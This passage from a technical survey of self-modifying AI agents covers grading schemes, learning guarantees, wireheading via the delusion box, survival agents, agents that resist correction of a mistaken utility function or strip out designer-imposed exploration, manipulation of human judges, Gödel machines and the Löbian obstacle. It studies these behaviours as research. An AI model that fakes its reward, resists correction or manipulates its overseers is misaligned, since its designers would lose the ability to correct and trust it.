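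Koch proposes distinguishing local from structural changes by how well they transfer to new tasks. If an agent improves in one maze but learns new mazes as slowly as before, the change is probably local. If it learns every new maze in half the time, its way of learning may have changed. But a fixed program could also learn faster with experience by storing useful habits as data. Koch accepts this for networks that adapt while their weights stay fixed. A transfer test alone tests only behaviour, so the interpreter argument applies to it too, and the tester may have to intervene inside the system.

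Koch finds no uncontroversial current example of a system that revises its own evaluation criterion. One difficulty is that the system needs a criterion for approving the revision. If it uses the old one, the change still rests on the old standard, and if it uses another, that one becomes the standard. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code it uses to improve itself, but it is an example of the structural regime because its selection criteria come from outside the system.

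Yampolskiy, in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, grades by the result instead. His three types are:

- *Modification* changes the code without improving it. Some viruses rewrite their text to avoid detection but keep the same algorithm.
- *Improvement* makes the program perform better, usually with diminishing returns. An optimising compiler applied to its own code might become 20% more efficient the first time and 3% the second, then soon stop improving.
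- *Recursive improvement* replaces the algorithm with a fundamentally better one, more than once, and each version is better than the original at improving later versions.

Buying more memory doesn't count as recursive improvement because it doesn't make the system better at improving itself, but designing a faster kind of memory could count. Yampolskiy also suggests counting how many fundamental improvements a system can make, from one to perhaps infinitely many. He doesn't say how to decide whether an improvement is fundamental, so two testers could get different counts for the same system.

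Some gradings apply only to language models. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes changes to prompts, to stored memories and skills, to a model's weights, and to the *scaffolding*, the code that organises the model's work. It treats scaffolding as the deepest layer. This order is debatable because a change to the weights can affect every answer, while a change to the scaffolding may add only one more attempt at a task.

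### What survives the change

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, asks whether anything that identifies the system survives an update. Let $U$ be the update and $\Pi$ an operation that keeps the states with some identifying property and removes all others. The update preserves this structure if

$$U\Pi = \Pi U.$$

When an update preserves the structure, states with the property keep it and states without it never acquire it. For example, if the property is having the original test suite, an update that changes only the planner preserves the structure because it leaves the tests alone, while one that replaces the tests does not.

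Perrier calls a system *self-modifying* if updates can change features that appear in its description of itself. It is *strongly self-modifying* if they can also change the description itself or the tests it uses to tell features apart. In *class A*, the system also builds its self-description from those tests. Let $D$ be the testing operation and $R$ the self-description. Perrier shows that the difference between updating before and after self-description is then a sum of terms that each contain the corresponding difference for testing:

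$$UR-RU=\sum_j A_j(UD-DU)B_j.$$

Unless these terms cancel, describing the system and then updating gives a different result from updating and then describing it. So if a system edits its tests, its old self-description may not be correct even after being updated.

Perrier concludes that such systems have no unconditional identity, but the proof shows only that any surviving structure has to meet an additional condition. For example, a serial number that updating, testing and self-description all leave alone would survive every rewrite, even if the system replaced all its tests. The grading is therefore useful only after someone has decided which property matters. Perrier cites the Darwin Gödel Machine both as an example of class A and as a system that preserves such a structure, because its benchmarks are fixed. The grade again depends on what counts as part of the system.

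### Whether improvement can continue

Zhang and colleagues start from John von Neumann's observation that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine consists of a working part and a description of the whole. The working part copies the description, builds a new machine from one copy, and attaches the other copy to it.

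Zhang and colleagues propose that self-improvement has a similar threshold, which they call *introspection*. An introspective program can simulate its own code for a limited number of steps. In their construction, $f_T$ simulates a program for at most $T$ steps, $V$ evaluates the result and $M$ modifies the code. They use the recursion theorem to obtain a program $\omega$ such that

$$\varphi_\omega \simeq \varphi_{M(V(f_T(\omega)))},$$

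where $\varphi_x$ is the function that program $x$ computes. Taken literally, this says that $\omega$ has the same input–output behaviour as its modified version, so the modification has not improved that behaviour. The argument actually needs a program that outputs a modified version of itself, and Kleene's form of the theorem provides one.

According to the *introspection threshold conjecture*, a system in this formal model can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with such an introspective program. Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite series of permitted changes can turn an introspective program into any possible source code, including that of much worse programs. They don't claim that crossing the threshold guarantees better performance, which also depends on how the program evaluates and modifies itself.

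The conjecture seems too strong outside their model. For example, the closed program that approaches the maximum Υ by searching for ever better tables of actions has to copy its own search routine, but it never needs to simulate itself. The conjecture also gives only a threshold, without grading the systems on either side of it. Zhang and colleagues think current language models have only partial introspection, because there is no evidence that they have complete access to their own workings.

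### When a self-modifying learner can still learn

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, divide a self-modifying learner into five parts:

- the *representation*, which determines what predictors it can express;
- the *architecture*, which determines how information flows between its components;
- the *algorithm*, which updates it from data;
- the *substrate*, meaning the kind of computer and memory it runs on;
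- the *metacognitive* part, which selects and approves changes.

Each kind of change can be judged by how it affects the set of predictors the agent can reach. A new architecture matters only if it changes this set. A new learning algorithm can leave the set unchanged, and a stricter approval rule can shrink it. The five parts therefore do not form a scale from shallow to deep modification.

They measure the size of the set by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of data points that its predictors can label in every possible way. Suppose an agent labels each number plus or minus by the sign of a polynomial at that number. With straight lines, it can label any two numbers in all four ways. It can't label three numbers plus, minus, plus in order, because a line changes sign at most once, so the VC dimension is 2. Each additional degree adds one to the VC dimension.

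An agent judged only on its existing data can be tempted to keep raising the degree. With 50 data points and completely random labels, a polynomial of degree 49 can fit every label while predicting new ones no better than chance. Wang and colleagues prove that the agent keeps its learning guarantee if and only if some finite $K$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{VC}\Bigl(\bigcup_{H\ \text{reachable}} H\Bigr)\le K.$$

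Here each $H$ is a set of predictors that the agent can reach through some series of rewrites. The guarantee is that, for any required accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough to get close to the best reachable predictor, whatever the distribution of the data.

The theorem requires a limit on the VC dimension of the union of all reachable sets, because limiting each set separately is not enough. For example, if every rewrite leaves the agent with a single fixed predictor, each set has a VC dimension of 0. But if the agent can choose any predictor, the union of these sets has no finite VC dimension.

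Wang and colleagues propose a *Two-Gate* rule that accepts a change only if the new predictor does better on separate data by a sufficient margin and stays within a limited set fixed in advance. With high probability, every accepted change reduces the true error by at least some amount $\tau$. If the error starts at 30%, the best predictor in the set has an error of 10%, and $\tau$ is 2 percentage points, the rule can accept at most ten changes. The agent must not be able to weaken the rule itself.

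The theorem assumes independent examples from a fixed distribution, whereas an agent's actions can change the data it receives. The guarantee has to cover even the worst distribution, so an agent that loses it may still learn a particular task. Nor does the guarantee ensure good predictions, since all the predictors the agent can reach may be poor. Wang and colleagues' proof that an agent will keep expanding this set assumes a utility that directly rewards capacity. Even without such a reward, an agent can lose the guarantee if its policy permits unlimited expansion.

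The measure does not account for running time, so the guarantee still holds if the learner is moved to an equivalent but much slower computer. It can fail if the learner is moved to a computer with a fixed, finite memory.

A later paper by the same researchers, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), keeps a five-part division but replaces architecture and substrate with internal state and reward. It describes an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections but gradually gives the corrections less weight. The agent may continue to do its task well, so ordinary tests show no change even though the same correction now has less effect. A complete description of the agent's policy would reveal the problem because it would include the response to every future correction, but no finite set of tests covers every case.

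### An illustrative scale based on complexity

One could combine complexity and Υ into a scale with two numbers. The following version is an illustration, not an accepted definition. Let $p$ be the current program and $q$ its successor. The size of the change is

$$\text{size}(p\to q)=K^T(q\mid p),$$

the length of the shortest program that outputs $q$ within $T$ steps when given $p$. The worth of the change is

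$$\text{worth}(p\to q)=\Upsilon_B(q)-\Upsilon_B(p).$$

$\Upsilon_B$ is a version of Υ that limits the agent's time and memory to a budget $B$ and stops each trial after a fixed number of rounds. It weights the environments by their time-bounded complexity. Both programs start with an empty history on the same machine.

In each of the four cases below, a different program of 10,000 bits rewrites itself after about a trillion ($2^{40}$) steps. Each program starts with a score of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The numbers are invented and based on the assumptions that the necessary fixed instructions take 20 bits and that no shortcut makes the new code easier to produce.

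| Rewrite | Size without a time limit | Size with a logarithmic time charge | Size with a limit of a million steps | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips one bit, which reverses the reward signal | 20 | 48 | 34 | −0.60 |
| Adds a useful 2,000-bit table | 20 | 60 | 2,020 | +0.10 |
| Adds a faster 300-bit routine | 20 | 60 | 320 | +0.05 |
| Adds 5,000 random bits it never uses | 5,020 | 5,034 | 5,020 | 0 |

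Without a time limit, the first three changes are equally small because, as in the bound on closed systems, one can produce each successor by running the old program until it rewrites itself. The instruction to do so takes 20 bits. The fourth program gets its random bits from outside, so running it again does not reproduce them.

Adding the logarithm of the running time, as Levin's measure does, hardly helps. A trillion steps add only 40 bits, so even the useful table counts as a 60-bit change. A strict limit of a million steps works better because the search can't be repeated in that time, so the description has to include the table itself. But the measured size depends on the limit. If the program had found the table within a million steps, the change would again count as 20 bits.

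The size of a modification does not predict its effect. Describing a one-bit flip takes 14 bits to identify which of the program's 10,000 bits to change, plus the fixed instructions. On a symmetric reference machine, this flip reverses the sign of the agent's score. Adding the random bits is a change more than a hundred times as large, but it has no effect on behaviour unless the bits slow the program down or use memory it needs. A scale that measured only size or only effect would therefore be misleading.

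The size of a change also depends on its direction. Deleting the 2,000-bit table later might take only 40 bits, while restoring it would take about 2,020 unless the program had kept a copy. A small change can therefore require a large one to undo it. The size also depends only on the starting and final programs, not on the steps between them. If an agent flips a bit a thousand times and ends where it started, it has made a thousand changes, but the total difference is close to zero.

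The tester has to decide whether stored data belongs to the program. If it does, saving a large photograph counts as a large self-modification. If it doesn't, an agent that runs an interpreter can change its behaviour completely without any recorded change to its program. Koch's regimes could add a third piece of information by recording which part changed, since a 34-bit edit might correct one table entry or replace the agent's criterion of success.

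To measure worth, the tester must also choose whether to let both programs keep rewriting themselves. If they can, the score of $p$ includes the rewards it earns after becoming $q$, so the difference in scores may reflect little more than $q$'s head start. Disabling further rewrites compares their current abilities more cleanly, but it gives $q$ no credit for being better at designing successors. A tester could report both results.

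A fixed time limit makes the size computable. For the 34-bit change, a computer would have to run about 17 billion shorter programs for up to a million steps each, which is feasible. The same search for a 2,020-bit change is impossible in practice. A tester can still get an upper limit on the size by writing a short patch that turns $p$ into $q$, although a much shorter one might exist. Both numbers also depend on the reference machine.

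None of the works compared above contains an accepted scale for degrees of self-modification. One informal proposal is to grade changes made through text by the text's entropy, but random text that does nothing would also get a high grade. Zhang and colleagues accept that Kolmogorov complexity may be a useful proxy for the length of a machine's description, but say that no single measure of a language model's complexity is currently available. They therefore define their threshold by what a system can do with a description of itself.

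## Which self-modifications a value-maximising agent chooses

A tester can evaluate a rewrite by scoring the intelligence of the old and new programs separately. A value-maximising agent instead compares the total value it expects to collect from now on, in its present environment, with and without the rewrite. The two comparisons can favour opposite choices, and an agent may maximise its expected value by becoming a program with almost no intelligence.

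### The Simpleton Gambit

The clearest example is the Simpleton Gambit, which Orseau and Ring introduced in 2011. The environment can read the agent's code but cannot change it. The environment offers the agent a very high reward for rewriting itself as a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same default action. According to LessWrong's *simpleton gambit*, a utility-maximising agent accepts, because no other course gives it as much utility. If the agent has misjudged the offer, it loses heavily, because it can no longer change its situation.

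Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.6 per step over the next 100 steps, or 60 in total, while the simpleton would get 1 per step if the offer is genuine. If a false offer yields no reward, the agent should accept whenever it thinks the offer is more than 60% likely to be genuine. The simpleton ignores its rewards, so its Υ is 0 on a symmetric reference machine. Accepting is still no mistake by the agent's own standard, because its value includes all the reward its successor collects.

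Agents with other objectives want other things from the environment. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper, define four kinds:

| Agent | Utility at each step | Weight of future steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward | Equal for a fixed number of steps |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations first meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with each step |
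| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicts the next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | Equal for a fixed number of steps |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | Counts only one step, a fixed distance ahead |

Here $\rho(h)$ is the probability that the agent initially assigned to the history $h$. The knowledge-seeking agent tries to minimise $\rho(h)$, because surprising observations rule out more hypotheses about the environment.

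These definitions determine which offers each agent would accept, provided that it believes the offer and foresees what it will become. The goal-seeking agent accepts if the environment promises to bring about the goal sooner. If the agent needs ten steps to reach the goal and the environment promises it in five, accepting a genuine offer is worth 32 times as much as refusing, so the agent should accept even if it thinks there is only a 4% chance that the offer is genuine. The prediction-seeking agent accepts if the environment promises to become predictable, as long as the utility function keeps using the original prediction formula. The knowledge-seeking agent accepts only if the environment promises the simpleton more surprising data than the agent could find for itself, since it has no use for rewards or predictable observations.

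### The delusion box

An agent may not need an offer from anyone. Ring and Orseau add a *delusion box*, a device between the environment and the agent's sensors that the agent can program to replace its observations with any others. Using the box to fake rewards is a form of *wireheading*, a term from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward centres of their brains. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) classifies the ways wireheading can happen as one moves from AIXI towards agents that are part of their environment.

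The reward-seeking agent sets the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ its average reward without the box. Using the box is then worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

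$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If the agent earns 0.6 per step honestly, it needs to be about 71% sure that the box exists, and if it earns 0.95 per step, it needs to be about 95% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to become this confident.

The goal-seeking agent can need much less confidence. If three faked observations would satisfy its goal and reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps, it uses the box when $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to produce a sequence it can predict. Both agents have to replace their observations of the world, whereas the reward-seeking agent replaces only the reward and still receives all other information.

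The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting reason to use the box. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau explained that an agent cannot surprise itself with data it has made up. But he added that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In random ones, it can mistake noise for information and might watch a detuned television forever, which he accepted could also be called self-delusion. He was then finishing a paper with Lattimore and Hutter on a version for random environments that avoids this problem.

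### When the reward-seeker becomes a survival agent

Ring and Orseau next let the environment overwrite the agent's code. An agent that can give itself the maximum reward can then lose it only by losing the program that operates the box. They compare this agent with a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 as long as its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. The two agents behave identically if both know the environment, the reward-seeking agent's code can change only into a simpleton that sets the box to show a reward of 0, and that agent can fake its reward without losing any information about the world. Under these conditions, the reward-seeking agent receives the maximum reward exactly when its code is intact.

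Ring and Orseau expect similar behaviour in realistic cases, but the result depends on what the simpleton would receive. If the simpleton left the box set to 1, the agent would have no reason to protect its code. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) argue in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the range of rewards also matters. Suppose a dead agent gets 0 forever. If a living agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1, staying alive is never worse than death. If the designer subtracts 1 from each of those rewards, an agent that expected 0.6 per step now expects −0.4 and does better by dying.

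Wanting to survive does not make an agent explore its world thoroughly. In one of Ring and Orseau's examples, the survival agent suspects that an action would delete its program for one step. After a certain point it never tries that action again, so it cannot discover that the danger has passed. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, but it still has to investigate the world because survival alone gives it no new information.

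### Three ways to value a rewrite

So far, the agents have tampered with their inputs or accepted a reward for a rewrite. An agent could also change the utility function that evaluates its inputs. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues show that the agent's choice depends on how it calculates the value of the future.

At each step, their agent chooses an ordinary action together with the utility function or policy it will have next. Let $u$ be its present utility function and $u'$ the next one, $\pi$ its present policy and $\pi'$ the next one, and $h'$ the history after the environment responds. The three possible values of an action $a$ are

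$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(ha) &= \mathbf{E}\bigl[u'(h') + \gamma V^{\text{hedonistic}}_{\pi}(h')\bigr],\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}}(ha) &= \mathbf{E}\bigl[u(h') + \gamma V^{\text{ignorant}}_{\pi}(h')\bigr],\\
Q^{\text{realistic}}(ha) &= \mathbf{E}\bigl[u(h') + \gamma V^{\text{realistic}}_{\pi'}(h')\bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

$V_\pi$ is the value of continuing with policy $\pi$. A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Ignorant and realistic agents judge all future steps by their present utility function. An ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself, while a realistic agent predicts the choices of the policy it will have after the modification.

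Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. It can give itself a utility function that always returns 1 by typing a command instead of a move. As a numerical example, suppose that each step is one game, a win is worth 1, and the agent wins 70% of its games. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights of all future games add up to 10. Suppose also that the agent uses the new utility function to choose moves after the current game, and then wins only 5% of the time because every move has the same utility.

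| Value function | Keep the old utility function | Adopt the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 7 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 7 | 7 |
| Realistic | 7 | 1.15 |

The hedonistic agent adopts the new function because it expects to be fully satisfied with every result. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it wrongly expects to keep winning 70% of its games, so it could make the change by accident. The realistic agent refuses because it counts 0.7 for the current game and only 0.45 for all the others.

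### The theorem and its assumptions

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. Neither condition is enough alone. The ignorant agent uses its current utility function but does not anticipate the effects. A hedonistic agent would adopt the utility function that is always satisfied even if it correctly predicted its later behaviour.

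The "if" part is a theorem about realistic agents. If the first policy, $\pi_1$, is optimal, then every later policy $\pi_t$ that the agent actually adopts satisfies

$$Q^{\text{realistic}}_1\bigl(h\,\pi_t(h)\bigr) = Q^{\text{realistic}}_1\bigl(h\,\pi_1(h)\bigr)$$

for every history $h$ that the agent reaches. The subscript on $Q$ means that the original utility function does the judging. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent adopted a successor that would choose a worse action after even one possible observation. The agent gives every observation some positive probability, so adopting this successor would have had a lower expected value than keeping $\pi_1$. An optimal agent would not have done it.

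The theorem permits the agent to rewrite itself, for example to save computation without changing any choice. It also permits a successor that would behave terribly in situations that never arise. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had already proved that an agent that rewrites itself only for a strict gain never does so. Everitt and colleagues' result is stronger because it holds however the agent chooses between equally good options. The "only if" part of their result is less general than it sounds, because it rests on theorems about hedonistic and ignorant agents, which can end up with arbitrarily bad policies but need not do so in every environment.

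The theorem also assumes that the environment's responses do not depend on how the agent modifies itself. This excludes the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment rewards the agent for a particular rewrite. A realistic agent would make that rewrite if the reward was high enough by its current utility function. The theorem does not cover the delusion box either, since faking the input to a utility function leaves the function unchanged. The chess agent would refuse to edit its goal, but it might tamper with the program that reports the result of the game.

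The agent must also know which of its actions modify it, and nobody else may change its program. Most importantly, its initial policy must be optimal. Such a policy already achieves the highest possible value, so no rewrite can improve on it. The theorem therefore shows that a perfect agent can avoid damaging itself, but not how an imperfect agent could improve.

### Small errors in choosing

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, tested what happens when the agent is only nearly optimal. Their agent starts within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value. They prove that by step $t$, its expected shortfall from then on can be as large as

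$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

and that in the worst case the agent comes within a factor of $\gamma$ of this limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit grows tenfold about every 22 steps. By step 67 it has reached 10, which is all the value there is. An equally imprecise agent that cannot modify itself never falls more than 0.01 short.

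Discounting causes the difference. At the start, the agent gives the rewards from step 67 onwards about a thousandth of their full weight. Adopting a successor that will fail completely at that point therefore lowers the present value by less than 0.01, which is within the agent's margin of error. Someone who cares only about the discounted total loses very little, but a designer who cares about the long run and used discounting only to simplify the calculation could lose almost everything.

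Errors in the agent's knowledge are less dangerous in this model. If its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, a perfect optimiser loses at most 0.2 out of 10. If its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by at most 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. These limits do not grow with time, because the agent makes only changes that look good given its almost correct knowledge. The same holds for an agent that discounts too steeply, but its loss can be large if its discount factor is far from the right one.

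The results describe worst cases and do not predict what a typical agent would do. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that nothing outside the agent can correct it. They suspect that more realistic models of error would give similar long-run results, but they have not proved this.

### Preserving the wrong goal

A realistic agent protects its utility function whether or not the function is what its designers wanted. If the designers discover a serious mistake and try to correct it, the agent will resist, because the correction would lower its expected utility as measured by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues accept this as a limit of their solution. Similarly, an agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value may rewrite itself to stop learning.

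AIXI can follow a bad prior forever. To prevent this, designers sometimes make agents explore more than their current beliefs justify, as in Lattimore's BayesExp. The agent expects this extra exploration to reduce its utility, so a realistic agent may remove it and return to the behaviour the designers were trying to prevent.

### Utility based on a model of the world

Hibbard proposed avoiding the delusion box by calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. In one of his examples, the agent uses sensors to observe a variable in the environment that is either true or false. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable.

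If the agent watches the variable, it can predict three steps out of four with certainty and guess the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it replaces its observations with invented ones, it can only guess and averages 0.5. It therefore leaves its sensors alone, because it needs accurate observations to predict well. It no longer has this reason if the environment is deterministic and it has already learned how the environment works, since it can then predict everything without looking.

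Hibbard supports the proposal with two small examples but gives no general proof. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. A utility function based on whether John Smith is healthy works only if the finished model contains something that matches "John Smith" and "healthy". Hibbard thinks designers know enough about the physical world to write such descriptions, but accepts that a description may match nothing in the model.

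### Hibbard's self-modelling agents

The value functions above require an agent to predict what its successor will do. An agent running on a computer with limited resources cannot simulate, in real time, the calculations it would make on a much faster computer. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, suggests that the agent instead learn from experience how its actions affect its later success.

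At time $t$, the agent looks back at each earlier step $i$ and calculates the value it has collected since:

$$ov_t(i) = \frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}.$$

The denominator scales the finite sum up to what an endless future at the same level would give. For example, three steps with a utility of 0.5 each and $\gamma = 0.9$ add up to 1.355, which scales to 5. The agent adds these values to its history as if they were observations. It then looks for the program $q$ that best explains the extended history, giving each program a prior weight of $2^{-|q|}$. It takes the action for which this program predicts the highest value.

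The programs come from a restricted class in which every program finishes, so the search is computable, though carrying it out exactly would take far too much computation. A short program is likely to explain the agent and its environment together, so the agent may also learn from improvements it sees in other agents. Hibbard compares this with chess, where the known relationship between a program's search depth and its playing strength lets people predict how strong a deeper-searching version will be before they build it.

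A self-modelling agent could still raise its score by changing the people who judge it. Hibbard's utility function uses the values that simulated humans in the agent's model assign to events. To detect manipulation, the agent compares how people would have judged a series of events before an action with how they judge the same events afterwards. If the total rises from 4 to 7, for example, the action has made people easier to please, so the agent records its value as 0.

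Hibbard offers three versions of this rule. The strictest rejects an action if it raises people's judgements at any later time, which would also rule out harmless actions such as teaching someone to enjoy an unfamiliar kind of music. The others use the average change or its trend. All three apply to past actions, so the agent has to generalise to actions it has not tried. An agent that has never manipulated anyone has no examples of its own to learn from. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent will always generalise correctly, and suggests estimating the probability that it will fail.

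## Checking that a self-modification is an improvement

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent with an optimal policy never harms itself by rewriting its code. An imperfect agent has more to gain from a rewrite, but it needs a way to tell improvements from mistakes. A *gate* is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed self-modification. Some gates require a mathematical proof that the change will help, while others compare the new version's test results with the old version's.

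### The Gödel machine

The best-known gate of the first kind is the *Gödel machine*, which Schmidhuber (2003) introduced in *Gödel Machines*. Its initial software consists of an ordinary problem solver, which interacts with the environment and may perform poorly, and a program that searches for proofs. The machine can rewrite both.

The programmers give the searcher a set of axioms, which describe:

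- how each instruction changes the contents of the computer's memory;
- what the memory contains at the start, including the code of the searcher itself;
- what the programmers know about the environment, such as a set of probability distributions that might govern it;
- the cost of each instruction and the reward for each kind of input;
- the utility function, for example the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life;
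- the usual rules of arithmetic and probability.

By the recursion theorem, software can contain a complete description of itself. The machine then works in four steps:

1. It runs short programs called *proof techniques*. A technique can extend the current proof with an axiom or with something that follows from earlier lines. It can also read part of the memory and add what it finds as a theorem, which lets the machine use its observations.
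2. The technique writes a candidate program, *switchprog*, that would carry out a rewrite.
3. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof is a *target theorem*. This states that running switchprog at a certain time, $t_1$, has a higher utility than continuing with the present software:

$$u(\text{switch at } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at } t_1).$$

4. If there is still time before $t_1$, the machine waits until then and hands control to switchprog, which can overwrite any part of the software.

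The search order uses the same idea as Levin's time-bounded complexity. Each technique $w$ has an initial probability $P(w)$, and in phase $i$ the machine runs it for at most $2^i P(w)$ steps. If a technique has a probability of $2^{-20}$ and needs 1,000 steps to produce a useful proof, the machine finds the proof by phase 30, after at most about two billion steps. This is very slow, but the machine can replace the search method if it proves that a different one is worth the computation needed to switch.

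Schmidhuber gives an example in which a useful proof is short. The problem solver is a time-limited version of AIXI that takes an enormous amount of time to set up. The axioms include the fact that the environment gives the maximum reward for repeatedly pressing a lever, so the machine can easily prove that it should skip the set-up and start pressing.

### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". He means that running the present switchprog has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another one. This is because the old software would keep searching if the machine did not switch, so the utility of not switching already includes the benefit of every rewrite the old software would make later.

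Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 per step. It has found a program that earns 2 per step, and if it goes on searching, it will find one that earns 5 per step after another 100 steps. Ignoring the cost of switching, it has three options:

| Choice | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Keep the present program until the search succeeds | 100 + 4,500 = 4,600 |
| Adopt the 2-point program and stop searching | 2,000 |
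| Adopt the 2-point program and continue the search | 200 + 4,500 = 4,700 |

A greedy machine might accept the second option because it doubles the reward per step. The Gödel machine can't, because the target theorem for that option is false. It can accept the third option if it finds a proof of the target theorem for that one.

The theorem compares a rewrite only with what the machine would otherwise have done. A far better program may exist that the searcher would never prove useful, and the machine may never prove any target theorem. Schmidhuber replies that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, people can't do much either. But engineers regularly adopt changes that did well in tests, without proving they are useful.

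Consistency is also a weaker condition than the theorem needs, because consistent axioms can be false. Suppose the axioms state that pulling a lever will always give a reward, but the rewards stop after a day. The machine may then produce a valid proof that it should become a program that pulls the lever forever, even though that program would get no reward after the first day.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

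A successor may also rewrite itself whenever it proves that a change is good. To show that such a successor is safe, the machine has to show that the successor's later changes will be good. If both versions use the same proof system, the machine cannot use the obvious argument that the successor will make only changes it has proved to be good and that whatever it proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares explain why in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described the problem in a 2013 draft and named it the *Löbian obstacle*.

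Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent with a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component suggests other actions. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof, in some system $T$, that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. Replacing itself with a successor is one of the possible actions. To approve a successor of the same design, the agent wants to use the principle

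$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \varphi, \text{ then } \varphi$$

for every statement $\varphi$ of the form "this action is at least as good as the fallback". By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this principle only for statements that it also proves outright.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves the principle for some $\varphi$. Adding the assumption that $\varphi$ is false gives an extended system that can prove that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. This is equivalent to the extended system's consistency, so the extended system proves its own consistency and must be inconsistent. Assuming that $\varphi$ is false therefore leads to a contradiction in $T$, so $T$ proves $\varphi$.

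If the agent could use the principle for every action, $T$ would therefore prove that every action, including terrible ones, is at least as good as the fallback. With a standard system such as ordinary set theory, the agent can't use the principle, so it rejects even rewrites that are obviously safe. This obstacle concerns successors whose behaviour depends on proofs the agent can't foresee. The agent could still approve a successor that follows a short fixed table by checking each entry.

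Simply adding trust as an axiom leads to what Fallenstein and Soares call the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants a button pressed but does not care when. If it does nothing now, it will be in the same situation at the next step. It reasons that its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later, so it is fine to wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system using probabilities instead of proofs has almost the same problem.

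They discuss two partial solutions. In one, each proof system can prove that the next weaker one is trustworthy. An agent that starts with the system $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses $T_0$ and can't approve any more successors this way.

The other solution allows an endless series of rewrites, but each system, $T_n$, trusts its successor, $T_{n+1}$, only about statements that a computer could refute with a finite check if they were false. "The AI does not destroy the world at any time" qualifies if the environment is computable, because a computer can check it step by step, but "Someone will eventually press the button" does not, because no finite wait can refute it. Comparisons of discounted utility can also take this form if the utilities and discount factors are computable fractions, because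 rewards in the distant future can change the total only slightly.

### Alexander's ranking of agents that trust each other

Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* derives a related limit from a different definition of intelligence. Its agents are programs that list what they know and don't act or observe anything. Each agent's score is an *ordinal*. The ordinals extend the counting numbers 0, 1, 2, … with infinite numbers, the smallest of which is $\omega$.

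Programs can represent ordinals. A program that prints nothing represents 0. A program that prints other such programs represents the smallest ordinal larger than all of theirs. A program that prints the program for 0 therefore represents 1, and one that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever represents $\omega$. Roughly, an agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal at least as large as the ordinals of all the programs that it knows represent ordinals.

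Suppose agent A knows the code of agent B and knows that B is truthful. A can write a program that prints every program that B knows to be a valid representation of an ordinal. Since B is truthful, A knows that this program is also valid. It represents an ordinal larger than any represented by the programs it prints. A can then write a second program that prints the first and represents a still larger ordinal. A's score is therefore strictly higher than B's.

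There is no infinite decreasing sequence of ordinals, so there is no infinite series of agents in which each one knows the next one's code and knows that the next one is truthful. The agents that start with $T_7$ face a similar limit. Alexander considers his result evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines.

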